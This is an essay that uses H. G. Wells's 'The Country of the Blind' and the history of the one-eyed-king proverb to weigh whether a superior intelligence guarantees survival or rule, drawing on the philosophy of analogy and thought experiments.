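# Does Intelligence Decide Who Survives and Who Rules? The Argument from H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind"

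## The claim, the proverb and what "decisive" means

"The Country of the Blind" is a short story by the English writer H. G. Wells, first published in *The Strand Magazine* in April 1904. In it, a sighted mountaineer, Nuñez, falls into a valley where everyone is blind. He expects to rule it, but has to work for one of the villagers and finally flees. People have since used the story to answer those who hold that a large enough advantage in intelligence settles who survives and who rules, whether the parties are species, peoples, individuals or machines.

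Nuñez arrives in the valley remembering the proverb "In the country of the blind, the one-eyed man is king." The proverb and the story cannot both be right as general rules about what an advantage brings, because Nuñez has two working eyes and cannot even get a hearing. But the proverb was always poor support for his hopes of ruling, because the people who explained it over the centuries mostly took it to be about something other than government.

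### The history of the proverb

The best-known written source is the *Adagia*, a collection of proverbs by the Dutch humanist Erasmus. The saying is adage 2396 in the modern critical edition, *Opera Omnia Desiderii Erasmi* (1981). Its heading is *Inter caecos regnat strabus*, "among the blind the squinter reigns". The entry then gives a Greek line and Erasmus's Latin version of it, *In regione caecorum rex est luscus*, "in the region of the blind, the one-eyed man is king".

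Erasmus probably first published the proverb in 1508, in the greatly enlarged collection he brought out in Venice. Accounts often date it to 1500, the year of his first and much smaller collection. The editors of this part of the *Adagia*, Felix Heinimann and Emanuel Kienzle, mark the entry as text of 1508. They also add a cross-reference wherever an adage already appeared in the 1500 book, and they give none here.

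The one eye in Erasmus's version of the proverb may come from a mistake. An ancient commentary on the *Iliad* says that in the city of the blind the *glamyros*, the bleary-eyed man, is king. Stoett's dictionary of Dutch proverbs, *Nederlandsche spreekwoorden, spreekwijzen, uitdrukkingen en gezegden* (1923), prints the Greek. In the later Greek collection that Erasmus used, under the name of Apostolius, a related word for bleary-eyed, *glamon*, has lost its first letter and become a man's name, Lamon, with a note that Lamon had only one eye. Erasmus took the supposed name for an adjective and, with the note in front of him, translated it as "one-eyed". Heinimann and Kienzle offer this reconstruction as likely, not certain.

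The saying is older than Erasmus, though. In *Salman und Morolf*, a twelfth-century German poem, his editors found a one-eyed king in the land of the blind. They also found a similar Latin saying, that the blind make a one-eyed man their leader, in a letter written in October 1453 by Enea Silvio Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II.

The proverb has several forms in Spanish. A 1578 printing of Hernán Núñez's proverb collection sets it in a blind man's house. Madroñal's *Los Refranes o proverbios en romance (1555), de Hernán Núñez, Pinciano* dates the collection's first printing to 1555. Pedro de Vega's commentary on the penitential psalms, from the first years of the seventeenth century, has the plainer *Entre los ciegos el tuerto es rey* ("Among the blind, the one-eyed man is ...").

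The familiar English wording, "In the kingdom of blind men, the one-eyed is king", comes from *Outlandish Proverbs*, a collection by the poet George Herbert published in London in 1640, some years after his death. Its library record lists the sayings as "selected by Mr. G.H.", and according to the Christian Classics Ethereal Library's page on the book, Herbert gathered and edited such sayings but did not make them up. People usually cite the book as *Jacula Prudentum*, the title of the enlarged 1651 edition.

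English writers knew the thought well before Herbert. Quote Garden's *“In the Kingdom of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man is King” Quotations*, an online compilation, includes a 1522 passage in which the poet John Skelton mocks Cardinal Wolsey, then the most powerful churchman in England, for his hobbling Latin and his pride in it. Skelton wrote that a one-eyed man is well-sighted when he is among blind men. Skelton's one-eyed man sees well compared with the blind, but he does not rule them.

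### How a saying about eyes came to be about rule

In a two-sentence explanation of the adage, Erasmus writes that a half-learned man passes for very learned among the unlearned, and that among beggars a man with a few coins is a Croesus, after the Lydian king famous for his wealth. In 1533 he added that the saying smacks of the dregs of the common people. Neither man in his examples rules the others. The half-learned man gains only a reputation, which he would lose among better-educated people.

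Later explanations are similar. Stoett quotes an older Dutch author, Tuinman, who took the proverb to mean that a man with some knowledge shines among the ignorant as if he were something great. Lorenzo de Zamora, a Spanish writer of 1611, introduced it by commenting that it takes little to be great in a small kingdom. Jean-Jacques Rousseau used it against himself, writing that he had passed for an excellent music teacher in one town because the others there were so bad. Segal, who includes the Rousseau passage in *Visually Challenged*, notes that most authors have used the image cynically, to belittle people who look good only beside much worse ones.

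The same idea appears much earlier, without the king, in Genesis Rabbah, a rabbinic commentary on Genesis from about the fourth or fifth century. Two rabbis disagree about why a verse calls Noah righteous "in his generations". In Sefaria's English text of the commentary, *Bereshit Rabbah*, Rabbi Yehuda takes the phrase to mean that Noah counted as righteous only beside the people of the Flood, and would not have in the time of Moses or Samuel. He says that in a market of the blind, people call a one-eyed man "the one of abundant light". He also describes a man who opens three barrels of wine, finds vinegar in the first two and wine starting to sour in the third, and settles for the third because the cellar has nothing better. Rabbi Neḥemya draws the opposite moral. If Noah managed to be righteous in such company, he would have been far more so in good company, just as balsam that smells sweet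 in a graveyard would smell sweeter outside it.

Segal doubts, with good reason, that the European proverb descends from this passage, since Erasmus never mastered Hebrew and had a Greek source available. The parallel is still useful because both rabbis treat the one-eyed man's advantage as a matter of rank within a group. They differ only on what we can infer about the man from that rank.

The proverb seems to mention ruling because it combines two old metaphors. One uses sight to stand for knowledge, as when Plato, in the seventh book of the *Republic*, has Socrates compare eyes dazzled on coming into the light with a mind in the same state. The other uses "king" for whoever ranks highest, as in "the king of beasts". Together they make a sentence that appears to be about politics but was used to talk about reputation. It is then easy to move from "ranks highest" to "gives the orders", as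 Nuñez does.

Piccolomini's version comes closest to real rule, since the one-eyed man does lead. The blind let him lead because they have noticed that he can do something they cannot, and they want him to do it for them. For a proverb to be about actual power, the others must also recognise the one-eyed man's advantage and choose to follow him, or he must find some way to force them.

### Surviving, leaving descendants and ruling

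The modern claim about intelligence descends from the political reading, and it usually covers more than kingship. People who say that the smarter party wins may mean that it stays alive, that its line continues, or that it gets its way over others. These outcomes occur separately more often than the word "wins" suggests.

An individual can survive for a long time without leaving descendants or ruling. Lonesome George, the last known giant tortoise of Pinta Island in the Galápagos, lived to about a hundred and died in 2012, leaving no known offspring despite his keepers' years of effort. A lineage can last even though its adults die quickly. Adult mayflies live for hours or a few days and most cannot eat, yet mayflies have existed for hundreds of millions of years, because the adults need only live long enough to mate and lay eggs. A ruler can also die young and leave no lasting line. Alexander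 the Great ruled from Greece to the Indus and died at thirty-two. Within about fifteen years, his former generals and their allies had arranged the killing of his son Alexander IV and of Heracles, a youth whom many took for another son, which ended his line.

In this report, a *survival advantage* is a higher chance of staying alive, for an individual, or of leaving descendants, for a lineage. *Dominance* is the power to make others comply or to take what they have. Staying alive, leaving descendants and having power can help one another. An animal has to live long enough to breed, and a ruler can often feed his children when others starve. But evidence for one of them is not evidence for another without a further argument. A trait that makes its bearers powerful might shorten their lives, and a species may last for ages while a stronger one dominates it.

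### Helpful or decisive

People also disagree, often without noticing, about how strong the claim is. The modest version is that intelligence helps *other things being equal*, so the more intelligent of two parties with the same numbers, equipment and position has the better chance. The astronomer Carl Sagan's view that it is better to be smart is an example. The ambitious version is that intelligence can give a *decisive advantage*, one large enough to win regardless of the other side's numbers, equipment or position.

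Both claims are about *P(g, x)*, the chance that the more intelligent of two parties gets the outcome in question, where *g* is the gap in their intelligence and *x* is everything else that separates them. The modest claim is that *P* rises with *g* when the parties are otherwise equal. The ambitious claim is that beyond some gap *g\**, *P* is close to 1 for every *x* that could realistically arise. The modest claim can be true while the ambitious one is false, because intelligence may raise the odds in every contest and still be too weak to overcome a bad position.

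Chess has both features. At every level of play, the stronger player tends to win from the usual starting position, and wins more reliably the bigger the difference in skill. But a world champion with only a king against a full set of pieces cannot checkmate, so no amount of skill can get him more than a draw.

Most real disputes fall between the two versions and are about how many soldiers, how much local knowledge or how many friends a given gap in intelligence can make up for. The phrase "whatever the other side has" always carries an unstated limit, since nobody means that a clever man would survive a fall from an aeroplane without a parachute. Anyone who calls an advantage decisive should therefore say how much it can outweigh.

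The two claims also require different evidence. Supporting the modest one requires comparing parties who are otherwise alike, or correcting for their other differences. A single defeat of the more intelligent party is weak evidence against the modest claim, but it can be strong evidence against the ambitious one if the defeat was clear and the gap in intelligence was as large as that claim requires. A defender of the ambitious claim can always reply that the gap was too small. That reply is fair if he said beforehand how large the gap had to be, but empty if he infers the size of the gap from who won.

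### Defining intelligence without assuming the answer

One popular definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which leads people to judge intelligence by who won. The definition is appealing because it covers people, animals and machines, and does not tie intelligence to school subjects. But in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that it also makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

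Almost everyone wants to stay alive and get others to cooperate, either as goals in themselves or as means to other goals. If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, then more intelligence means more ability to survive and get one's way, so the claim is true by definition and no observation could count against it. In Wells's valley, the villagers get what they want and Nuñez does not, so by this definition the villagers were the intelligent ones and the story is no counterexample. If Nuñez had become king, the same definition would make him the intelligent one. The definition fits both endings equally well, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

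Defenders of this definition can say that intelligence is the ability that remains once resources are equal. To measure it, we would compare how much two agents achieve with the same means across the same wide range of situations. Stalin would then no longer rank first, or at least his power would no longer show that he should, since he had a state and a secret police and the people he is compared with did not. The revised definition is better, but it builds in the condition "other things being equal", so it makes only the modest claim true by definition, and only on average over those situations. It still leaves open whether intelligence can beat superior numbers or a better position.

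It is safer to define intelligence separately from outcomes, so here it means *the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems*. Success in reaching one's goals depends on this ability and on much else. The claim that "the more intelligent party survived" could then turn out to be false, because an observer can in principle judge how well someone learns and reasons without knowing whether that person later survived or ruled.

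The definition includes political cunning as well as mathematics, because working out what another person wants, or how he will react to a threat, is reasoning about a new problem. Luck does not count as intelligence, and neither does an office, an army or a good reputation, even if someone used cunning to get it. Knowledge taken over from others does not count either, although learning it quickly does. The boundary is sometimes unclear. A practised negotiator, for example, uses both experience and quick thinking, and no test separates the two cleanly. Comparing species is harder still, because a crow and an octopus cannot take the same test, and biologists often have to rely on brain size or a few laboratory puzzles.

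## What happens in Wells's story and why sight fails

Nuñez can see and the villagers cannot, an advantage that is easier to identify than a gap in intelligence. Wells also makes him intelligent. In Standard Ebooks' *The Country of the Blind*, which follows the later book version of the story, the narrator calls him "acute and enterprising" and says that he has seen the world and reads books in an original way. He makes some foolish mistakes in the valley, but his failure needs an explanation other than stupidity.

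### The valley and the newcomer

The valley lies high in the Andes of Ecuador. Its first settlers, a small group of mixed descent, went there to escape a cruel Spanish ruler. A strange disease soon began to blind their children, and one man left to look for a religious cure. While he was away, a volcanic eruption set off landslides that closed the only way in. The story he told outside grew into a legend about a country of blind people.

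The settlers lost their sight slowly enough to prepare for it. Those who could still see a little led the blind children around until they knew every part of the valley, and the community learned to manage fire in stone stoves without sight. The valley had no thorns, harmful insects or dangerous animals, and it had plenty of spring water for pasture and crops. By the time Nuñez arrives, the valley's people have been blind for fourteen generations.

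He gets there by accident. English climbers have hired him to replace a sick guide on a fictional peak, Parascotopetl. One night he slips from their camp and falls down a series of snow slopes, cushioned by an avalanche. He breaks no bones but loses his knife and his ice-axe. The next day he climbs down to a tidy village with paved paths and no windows. He shouts and waves at three men, who face the wrong mountainside when they answer. Once he realises that they are blind, the proverb about the one-eyed king keeps running through his head.

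The three men feel Nuñez all over, compare his hair to a llama's, and decide that the rocks have only just produced him. He stumbles twice on the way to the village. In the elders' unlit house, he falls over one man's feet and strikes someone else in the face. When he says he comes from near Bogotá, the villagers think "Bogotá" is his name. He tries to tell the elders about the sky and the mountains, but they treat this as a new creature's babble, and the eldest tells him he must exist to learn from them and serve them. Nuñez, who already thinks of himself as their heaven-sent king, is half amused and half insulted.

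### Revolt and surrender

For the first few days he obeys and learns the local customs while planning a coup. He first tries to persuade the villagers. His talk of the sky amuses them, then shocks them, because they believe that a smooth roof of rock covers the world and that denying this is wicked. He also fails twice to demonstrate his sight, and picks up a spade, meaning to knock one or two of them down.

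He finds that he cannot hit a blind man in cold blood. The villagers, who heard him take the spade, order him to put it down. He shoves one of them against a wall and runs into the meadows. A line of men with spades and sticks comes after him, stopping now and then to sniff and listen. When they have nearly surrounded him, he hits one of them and breaks through. Then he panics, throws his spade at another man, misses by a yard, and escapes through a small door in the wall around the valley.

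He spends two nights and days outside the wall without food or shelter. Then he comes back, weeping, and tells the villagers that he was mad, that the word "see" means nothing, and that there is a very smooth roof of rock above the world. They whip him and make him do their simplest and heaviest work as the serf of a man called Yacob. When he falls ill, they nurse him kindly but make him lie in the dark. Their philosophers lecture him about the roof until he almost believes in it.

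In time Nuñez falls in love with Yacob's youngest daughter, Medina-saroté, whose clear-cut face and long eyelashes count as ugly in the valley. Her sisters and the young men oppose a marriage because they think he is an idiot who would disgrace the family and corrupt the race. After examining Nuñez, the village doctor concludes that his bulging, restless eyes constantly irritate his brain, and that removing them would make him sane and "a quite admirable citizen". Medina-saroté enjoys his descriptions of the stars but thinks he imagines them. She begs him to agree to the operation, and he does. On his last morning with eyes he goes off to be alone, sees the sunrise on the mountains, and starts to climb. By nightfall he lies far above the valley, bruised and bleeding but smiling.

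### Why the sighted man does not become king

Nuñez lacks six things that might have turned his sight into power: fit with his surroundings, trust, time to learn, numbers, equipment, and independence from the villagers. Most advantages outside the story also depend on at least some of these conditions.

The valley suits people who cannot see. Every path runs at a constant angle to the others and has its own notch on the kerb, and the villagers long ago cleared away anything they might trip over. They sleep through the warm day and work in the cold of the night. Their houses are dark inside, so Nuñez falls over when he goes in. He can still see what is happening far off, in the open and in good light, but the villagers seldom need to know that. At close range they do as well or better without eyes. They can hear a man's slightest gesture and even his heartbeat from a dozen paces, and they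 can tell people apart by smell. On his first evening Nuñez tries to show off by hiding from a man who has come to fetch him, but the man hears him take two stealthy steps off the path and tells him not to trample the grass.

He also cannot explain his advantage. The villagers speak a kind of Spanish, but their words for visible things have faded or changed. One man tells him there is no such word as "see", and when Nuñez quotes the proverb, the man asks what "blind" means. An interpreter could not have helped, because the villagers have no experience of sight. By then they have decided that he is a half-formed creature who talks nonsense, and whatever he does next seems to them to confirm it. They even blame his revolt on idiocy, which may be why they punish it so lightly.

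Nuñez could have proved his sight by demonstration instead of words, but he chooses his demonstrations badly. One morning he sees Pedro, one of the three men who first met him, on path Seventeen, still too far away to hear or smell, and announces that Pedro will soon arrive. Pedro turns onto path Ten and walks off towards the outer wall. Nuñez had seen him correctly, but he had also predicted where Pedro would go next, which he could not see. When he later asks Pedro to back him up, Pedro denies the whole thing. Next Nuñez climbs a slope with one of the villagers and promises to describe everything that happens among the houses. He sees some people come and go, but the villagers test him only on what happens inside or behind the houses, where he can see nothing.

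Nuñez could have set a better test by asking a few villagers to walk into an open meadow, out of hearing of a judge beside him, and to sit, stand or lie down as they pleased. He would have told the judge what each of them was doing, and the judge could have checked with them afterwards. The villagers might have dismissed one success as luck, but they would have struggled to explain twenty. The test would still have needed some trust, because the people in the meadow would have had to take part and report honestly, and Pedro at least would not have done so after the dispute over path Seventeen.

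With more time, Nuñez might have thought of such a test, or stopped stumbling. The villagers had fourteen generations to fit their habits and their valley to each other, while he is plotting to rule them within five days of arriving. Yacob and Medina-saroté both say later that he has improved, but by then he is learning to be a good serf.

During the fight, the villagers' numbers matter more than Nuñez's sight. They advance in a spreading line along several paths, talk to one another constantly, and stop together to listen. When Nuñez runs for a gap, the men on either side hear his steps and rush to close it. They only have to listen for one man, while he has to watch for all of them, and he trips because he is trying to look everywhere at once. He also has no equipment that might make up for being alone. He lost his knife and ice-axe when he fell into the valley, so he fights with a garden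 spade against men who have spades and stakes, and then he throws the spade away.

Outside the wall, Nuñez discovers how much he depends on the villagers, who have all the food. He thinks of catching a llama and killing it with a stone, but the llamas distrust him and spit when he comes near. It freezes at night, and by the second day he is shivering and afraid. He gives up his claim to see in exchange for a meal. The villagers need nothing that sight could give them, since they already have enough to eat and wear, as well as music and days of rest. Unlike the one-eyed leader in Piccolomini's version of the proverb, Nuñez has no service to offer them, so he can bargain only with threats.

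Nuñez's conscience matters too, though probably less than it first appears. It stops him from attacking when surprise might have helped, and from outside the wall he still cannot bring himself to go down and murder a blind man. But he does hit one when cornered, so his reluctance has limits. He also realizes that killing one villager might frighten the rest into accepting his terms, but that sooner or later he would have to sleep. Without an ally to guard him, he would then lose power.

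### Where sight and cleverness do succeed

Sight does sometimes help Nuñez. When the young men are angry about the proposed marriage, one of them insults and strikes him. Nuñez hits back and finds, for the first time, that seeing gives him an advantage, even at twilight. Sight is enough here, though it wasn't in the meadow, because he faces one man at close quarters and only has to win a fistfight. Nobody attacks him again, but he gains nothing else from the victory. The villagers still refuse the marriage, and the doctor soon proposes to cut out his eyes.

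Sight also gets him out of the valley. He studies the cliffs from below and picks a route gully by gully, with a second choice in case the first fails. No villager could have planned that climb. He leaves in the early morning, when the villagers have finished work and gone to bed, and Wells mentions no pursuit. Their habit of sleeping through the daylight helps him in this one respect, although he notices it only when he has given up hope of ruling.

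The valley's history is better evidence that exceptional people can change a society. In its early days, chance produced someone with an original mind who could also "talk and persuade", and later another like him. Both influenced the community, which grew in understanding. Wells also writes of "blind men of genius", perhaps the same two, who questioned the old tales of a seeing world and replaced them with what the narrator drily calls saner explanations. Unlike Nuñez, these thinkers had grown up in the valley, spoke as its people did, and had whole lifetimes to persuade them.

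The valley's early blind thinkers succeeded without being right. They rejected true stories about the outside world, and the belief in a stone roof was presumably among the ideas that replaced them. The doctor is a similar figure, whom Wells describes as philosophical and inventive. He examines Nuñez and reaches a coherent but wrong diagnosis, which the elders accept immediately. Clever people therefore do have influence in the valley, and the doctor uses his to propose removing Nuñez's eyes, the only working ones there.

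### The other endings

Wells never states in the 1904 story that Nuñez dies. In the magazine text, which Victorian Voices reproduces, Nuñez lies still at nightfall, smiling as if he were content merely to have escaped. In the book version, Wells added that Nuñez had been higher up earlier, so he may have slipped or turned back. This version leaves him "peacefully contented" under the stars. Peñalba García (2015), in *My World Is Sight*, calls the mountainside the scene of his death. Death is the more likely reading because he has no food, shelter or climbing gear, although he survived a night on the mountain at the start of the story after a much worse fall.

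Wells hesitated a good deal before settling on the climb as the ending. Patrick Parrinder, who studied the manuscripts for Science Fiction Studies (1990), found three earlier versions of the ending in which Nuñez apparently cannot break his emotional ties with the people of the valley. In those versions, affection would have kept Nuñez in the valley more securely than the wall did.

Wells changed the ending again in 1939, for a Golden Cockerel Press edition of 280 copies that printed the old and new versions together. Searles (1990), in *More (on) Revisions of “The Country of the Blind”*, puts the new material at about 3,000 words, mostly at the end. In this version, Nuñez notices that a serious fault has opened in the cliffs since his arrival and realises that the rock will come down on the village. He tries to warn the villagers, but they take his excitement as the final proof that he is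 mad and drive him out. When the cliff falls, he and Medina-saroté escape at the last moment through the new gap in the mountains and eventually reach the outside world.

The couple marry and settle with his family in Quito, where he does well as a tradesman, and they have four children, all of whom can see. Medina-saroté still mourns the valley. She refuses to consult eye doctors who might give her sight, and says the visible world may be beautiful, "but it must be very terrible to see".

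Sight helps Nuñez far more in the 1939 version than in the 1904 version. He sees a danger that the villagers have missed despite their sharp hearing and long experience of the valley. His sight gives him a survival advantage in both senses, since he stays alive and leaves descendants. He still has no power over the villagers, who stay under the cliff because they do not believe him. Medina-saroté cannot see the danger either, but she survives because she is with someone who can. His sight could have saved the villagers too, but only if they had trusted him.

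In his introduction to the 1939 edition, which Searles quotes, Wells explained how the two versions differ. The first stressed the "spiritual isolation of those who see more keenly than their fellows", and its visionary dies an outcast while the blind remain secure and pleased with themselves. In the second, the visionary sees destruction coming to people he has learned to love and can do nothing to save them. In 1944, Searles had interpreted the landslide as a punishment that Wells thought the real world deserved. That interpretation is harsher than Wells's own account, which reads more like grief.

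### Colonial satire and the lone visionary

Critics have also read the story as a satire on colonial confidence. Peñalba García compares it to the imperial adventure novels that were popular in Britain from the mid-1880s, such as Rider Haggard's *King Solomon's Mines*, in which an explorer travels to a distant land and meets a people with strange customs. She writes that the invader in these novels is typically a prophet who gains standing through his command of language. Wells reverses this pattern. The villagers think Nuñez has only the beginnings of speech, rename him Bogota, make him a serf and object that he would corrupt their race. She adds that imperial rhetoric could have justified even the operation on his eyes. The villagers offer it as a cure that will raise him to their level.

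She also takes up Alex Boulton's point, from a 1995 article on the story in The Wellsian, that Wells lets readers see the arrogance and dogmatism of both sides. Nuñez calls the villagers idiots, and they say the same of him. Neither side learns much from the other, although the villagers have less need to.

The colonial reading fits Nuñez's state of mind very well. Before he knows anything about the villagers, he assumes that coming from a bigger world entitles him to rule their smaller one. The story is less exact as a picture of colonial conquest, because Nuñez is a hired guide from Ecuador with no army or government behind him, and the villagers are descended from settlers. Wells can therefore mock the confidence of colonisers without explaining how real conquerors, who seldom arrived alone and unarmed, so often got what they wanted.

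Peñalba García also compares Nuñez to the prisoner in Plato's *Republic* who has left the cave and seen the sun, and who cannot make the others believe him. The comparison is strong in that neither man is believed. But Plato's prisoner once shared the cave with the people he fails to convince, while Nuñez is a stranger in the valley. Nuñez is also eager to rule, and Plato thought that the best rulers were those least eager to do so.

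In *A Summary and Analysis of H.G. Wells's 'The Country of the Blind'*, Tearle (2021) agrees that the colonial reading goes only so far. He finds it more productive to read the story as a clash between an individual and a collective, and he compares Nuñez with Winston Smith, the rebel broken by the state in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Tearle points out that Nuñez is right about the world outside the valley but still deluded, because he underestimates what many people can do to one man who disagrees with them. This is close to Wells's own description of those who see more keenly than their fellows, but that description is more favorable to Nuñez than the story is, since it omits that he had decided to be king before he tried to make anyone understand him.

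## What the story can and cannot show about intelligence

Wells wrote about sight, so people who cite him in disputes about intelligence are arguing by analogy. An *argument by analogy* is an inference that two cases alike in some respects are also alike in another. Here, people compare a sighted man among the blind to a highly intelligent party among less intelligent ones. They infer that superior intelligence, like sight in the story, brings its owner no power.

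### The argument step by step

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Nuñez has a real ability that everyone else in the valley lacks.
2. The valley's surroundings, its tests of competence and its institutions all suit people without that ability.
3. For that reason the ability seldom helps him there, he cannot prove that he has it, and the villagers treat it as an illness.
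4. So a real superiority can be useless, or even harmful to its owner, where the surroundings, tests and institutions suit those who lack it.
5. Intelligence depends on its setting in the same way. It needs problems that it can solve, people who can recognise the solutions, and some arrangement that rewards the solver.
6. So one party could be far more intelligent than its neighbours and still end up under their control.

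Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step, which contains the analogy. The last step is only that the more intelligent party *could* lose. This challenges the view that intelligence gives a decisive advantage, but not the more modest claim that it helps, other things being equal. It doesn't follow from the six steps that clever people usually lose or that intelligence matters little, although some people want the story to support such claims.

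### Hanson's milder lesson

In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Do One-Eyed Rule Blind?*, the economist Robin Hanson blames Nuñez more than the valley's people and reads the story as a warning about arrogance. Nuñez overestimates what sight offers and underestimates what people can do without it. Hanson's evidence includes Nuñez's failed attempt to hide and his promise to describe what happens among windowless houses. Hanson thinks it is possible to prove a powerful new insight to others, and that Nuñez could have succeeded by first mastering the skills and practices of the blind, then looking for simple, clear ways to show how sight gave him an advantage within them.

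The order of these steps matters. A newcomer who learns the local skills first finds out what the locals care about, which helps him choose a test that will impress them. He also becomes competent by their standards, so they have a reason to listen when he makes a strange claim. Nuñez offers his demonstrations within days of arriving, when the villagers know him mainly for his stumbling.

Hanson's plan was realistic in the valley because, before the revolt, the villagers fed Nuñez, put up with his clumsiness and encouraged him to learn, and once or twice one or two of them sat and listened to him talk about sight. The plan would not have worked if they had driven him out on the first day. Hanson's idea of success is also modest. A man who proves he can see might become a valued specialist, like the village doctor, but the elders would still make the decisions. The post therefore explains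 how Nuñez could have gained a hearing, but not how he could have ruled.

### How philosophers judge analogies

Analogies give weaker support than proofs or statistics. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book by the philosopher Paul Bartha, Easwaran points out that people typically use analogies on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definite. Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), surveys the standards for judging them.

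Counting likenesses and differences fails as a way to judge an analogy because many of them are irrelevant. Bartha repeats an example from the philosopher Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logic as "has the same length as", applied to lines. In both cases, if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. But this likeness gives no reason to conclude that lines of the same length gather in groups, as swans of the same colour often do.

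Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 to set out an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Reading across the table compares the two cases. Reading down a column shows how the features of one case connect with one another. For Wells's story, the table might look like this:

| | Sight in the valley | Intelligence among less intelligent people |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Nuñez knows true things that the villagers do not | Its owner reaches true conclusions that others miss |
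| Likeness | The villagers manage with hearing, smell and well-kept paths | Others manage with experience, habit and inherited knowledge |
| Likeness | The villagers cannot check directly what Nuñez sees | Others often cannot follow the reasoning |
| Difference | The villagers have no sight at all | Everyone has some intelligence |
| Difference | Seeing well does not help Nuñez understand why he is failing | Reasoning well may help its owner understand why he is failing |
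| Inference | Nuñez gains no power | The more intelligent party may gain no power |

Hesse set three requirements for a good scientific analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected with the one inferred, and the cases must have no known essential differences. Bartha thinks these requirements exclude too much. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity he studied in his laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Metal points attracted the laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

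Bartha instead requires that the shared features be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and that there be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the other case. A difference between the cases is serious only if it breaks that connection.

Wells's story easily meets the first demand because he narrates each step of the connection. Nuñez falls in the dark houses, so the villagers think he is half-formed and dismiss what he tells them. He then turns to force, but he is outnumbered and hungry, and he loses. The second demand is harder to meet because both differences in the table could break the connection.

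A similarity can also count against an analogy's conclusion. Bartha takes an example from McKay, who noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and that simple life might therefore exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today. Similarly, a real person with an enormous lead over his neighbours resembles Nuñez more closely than a person with a small lead does, but an enormous lead should normally make failure less likely. The exception is a lead so large that nobody can understand it, which is part of Nuñez's trouble.

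### What an invented case can prove

A single invented case can refute a claim that something must always happen. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls thought experiments of this kind "necessity refuters", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*. Richard Feldman thought some of them were simpler still, just plain counterexamples, according to *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman*. Applied to Wells, the reasoning is that if a superior ability necessarily made its owner king, nobody could coherently describe a man who has it and fails to become king. Wells describes such a man, so the ability does not guarantee kingship.

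This works against the proverb if somebody reads it as a law without exceptions. It works less well against a careful defender of decisive advantage, whose claim covers only situations that could realistically arise. A counterexample to that claim has to be realistic as well as coherent, and the valley is only partly realistic. A lone stranger might well depend on suspicious hosts for food, but it is unrealistic that they could hear his heart beating from a dozen paces.

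An invented case cannot establish what *usually* happens, because its author decided how it would end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, named this mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was criticizing people who responded to discussions of advanced AI by citing films such as *The Terminator*. A novelist selects events because they make a good story, so they are not a fair sample of anything. For example, in Wells's 1939 ending the same man in the same valley is saved by his sight, but it would be absurd to count the two versions as one defeat and one success for sight.

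The objection that Wells chose the conditions is therefore correct, and the story cannot be used as evidence of how often an ability brings power. It can still be used to identify conditions that might matter. Aristotle's account of arguing from an example, which Bartha also describes, helps to separate these uses. Aristotle's speaker argues that the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans, because the Thebans' own war against a neighbouring people, the Phocians, turned out badly. He infers that wars against neighbours are bad and applies this rule to Athens. The general rule is the weak point, since one war can suggest it but hardly prove it. In Wells's case the rule is that an ability brings power only under certain conditions. Readers find it believable because of what they already know about hunger, sleep and outnumbered men, and Wells only had to remind them of it.

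Charles Darwin made a similarly modest claim for an analogy in 1860, when he told a correspondent that the work of animal and plant breeders made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that this justified testing the idea against a large number of facts. Wells's story can justify testing the list of conditions against real cases, but only those cases can provide the proof.

### Is sight enough like intelligence?

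The most common objection to step 5, that sight is a sense and intelligence is not, is weak as it stands. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things related are themselves alike. Sight and intelligence therefore need to match only in how each relates to the tasks that call for it and the people who judge its results. A skilled surgeon on a ship with no surgical instruments has the same problem as a sighted man in a dark room, although surgery is not a sense either.

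The objection is much stronger if it distinguishes sight from intelligence. Sight lets Nuñez perceive distant things, but it doesn't help him understand why the villagers laugh at him or what would change their minds. Working that out takes intelligence, at least if intelligence includes understanding other people. Someone more intelligent than Nuñez might have noticed on the first evening that the villagers could hear every step he took. He would have put off the revolt, learned the paths, and chosen a test in the open. Hanson's reading supports the case for decisive advantage here, because if Nuñez failed through arrogance and poor planning, a better thinker would have avoided at least those mistakes.

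This is the best reply to the argument from Wells, and it removes part of the analogy. Intelligence can help a person get around some obstacles that sight cannot, but only if a way around exists and the person finds it in time. After two nights outside the wall, Nuñez needs food more than an explanation of his failure. If the villagers had locked a brilliant stranger in a dark room as soon as he arrived, he could have understood his position perfectly and still been unable to leave. The difference between sight and intelligence makes the intelligent party less likely to fail, though we cannot tell from a story how much less likely. It therefore weakens step 5 without refuting it.

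The other difference in the table also favours the intelligent party. The villagers have no sight, so they cannot understand what Nuñez claims to have. But people of ordinary intelligence can often check an answer they could never have found. Someone who cannot design a lock can tell whether a key opens it, and a farmer who knows no chemistry can compare two harvests. A very intelligent person can therefore win over less intelligent people by producing results, if the results come soon enough for them to notice and nobody else takes the credit. Where results take decades, or where success means that a disaster does not happen, he is closer to Nuñez's position.

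A second objection is that Wells never shows Nuñez to be a better reasoner than the villagers. He calls Nuñez acute, but the villagers also reason well, from different evidence. An elder explains that the world contains angels, which people can hear singing and fluttering but can never touch. Nuñez is puzzled until he thinks of birds. The elder's account is a fair attempt for someone who knows birds only by sound. The doctor's diagnosis is also a reasonable inference from a false assumption, since he has examined only one pair of working eyes and their owner behaves oddly.

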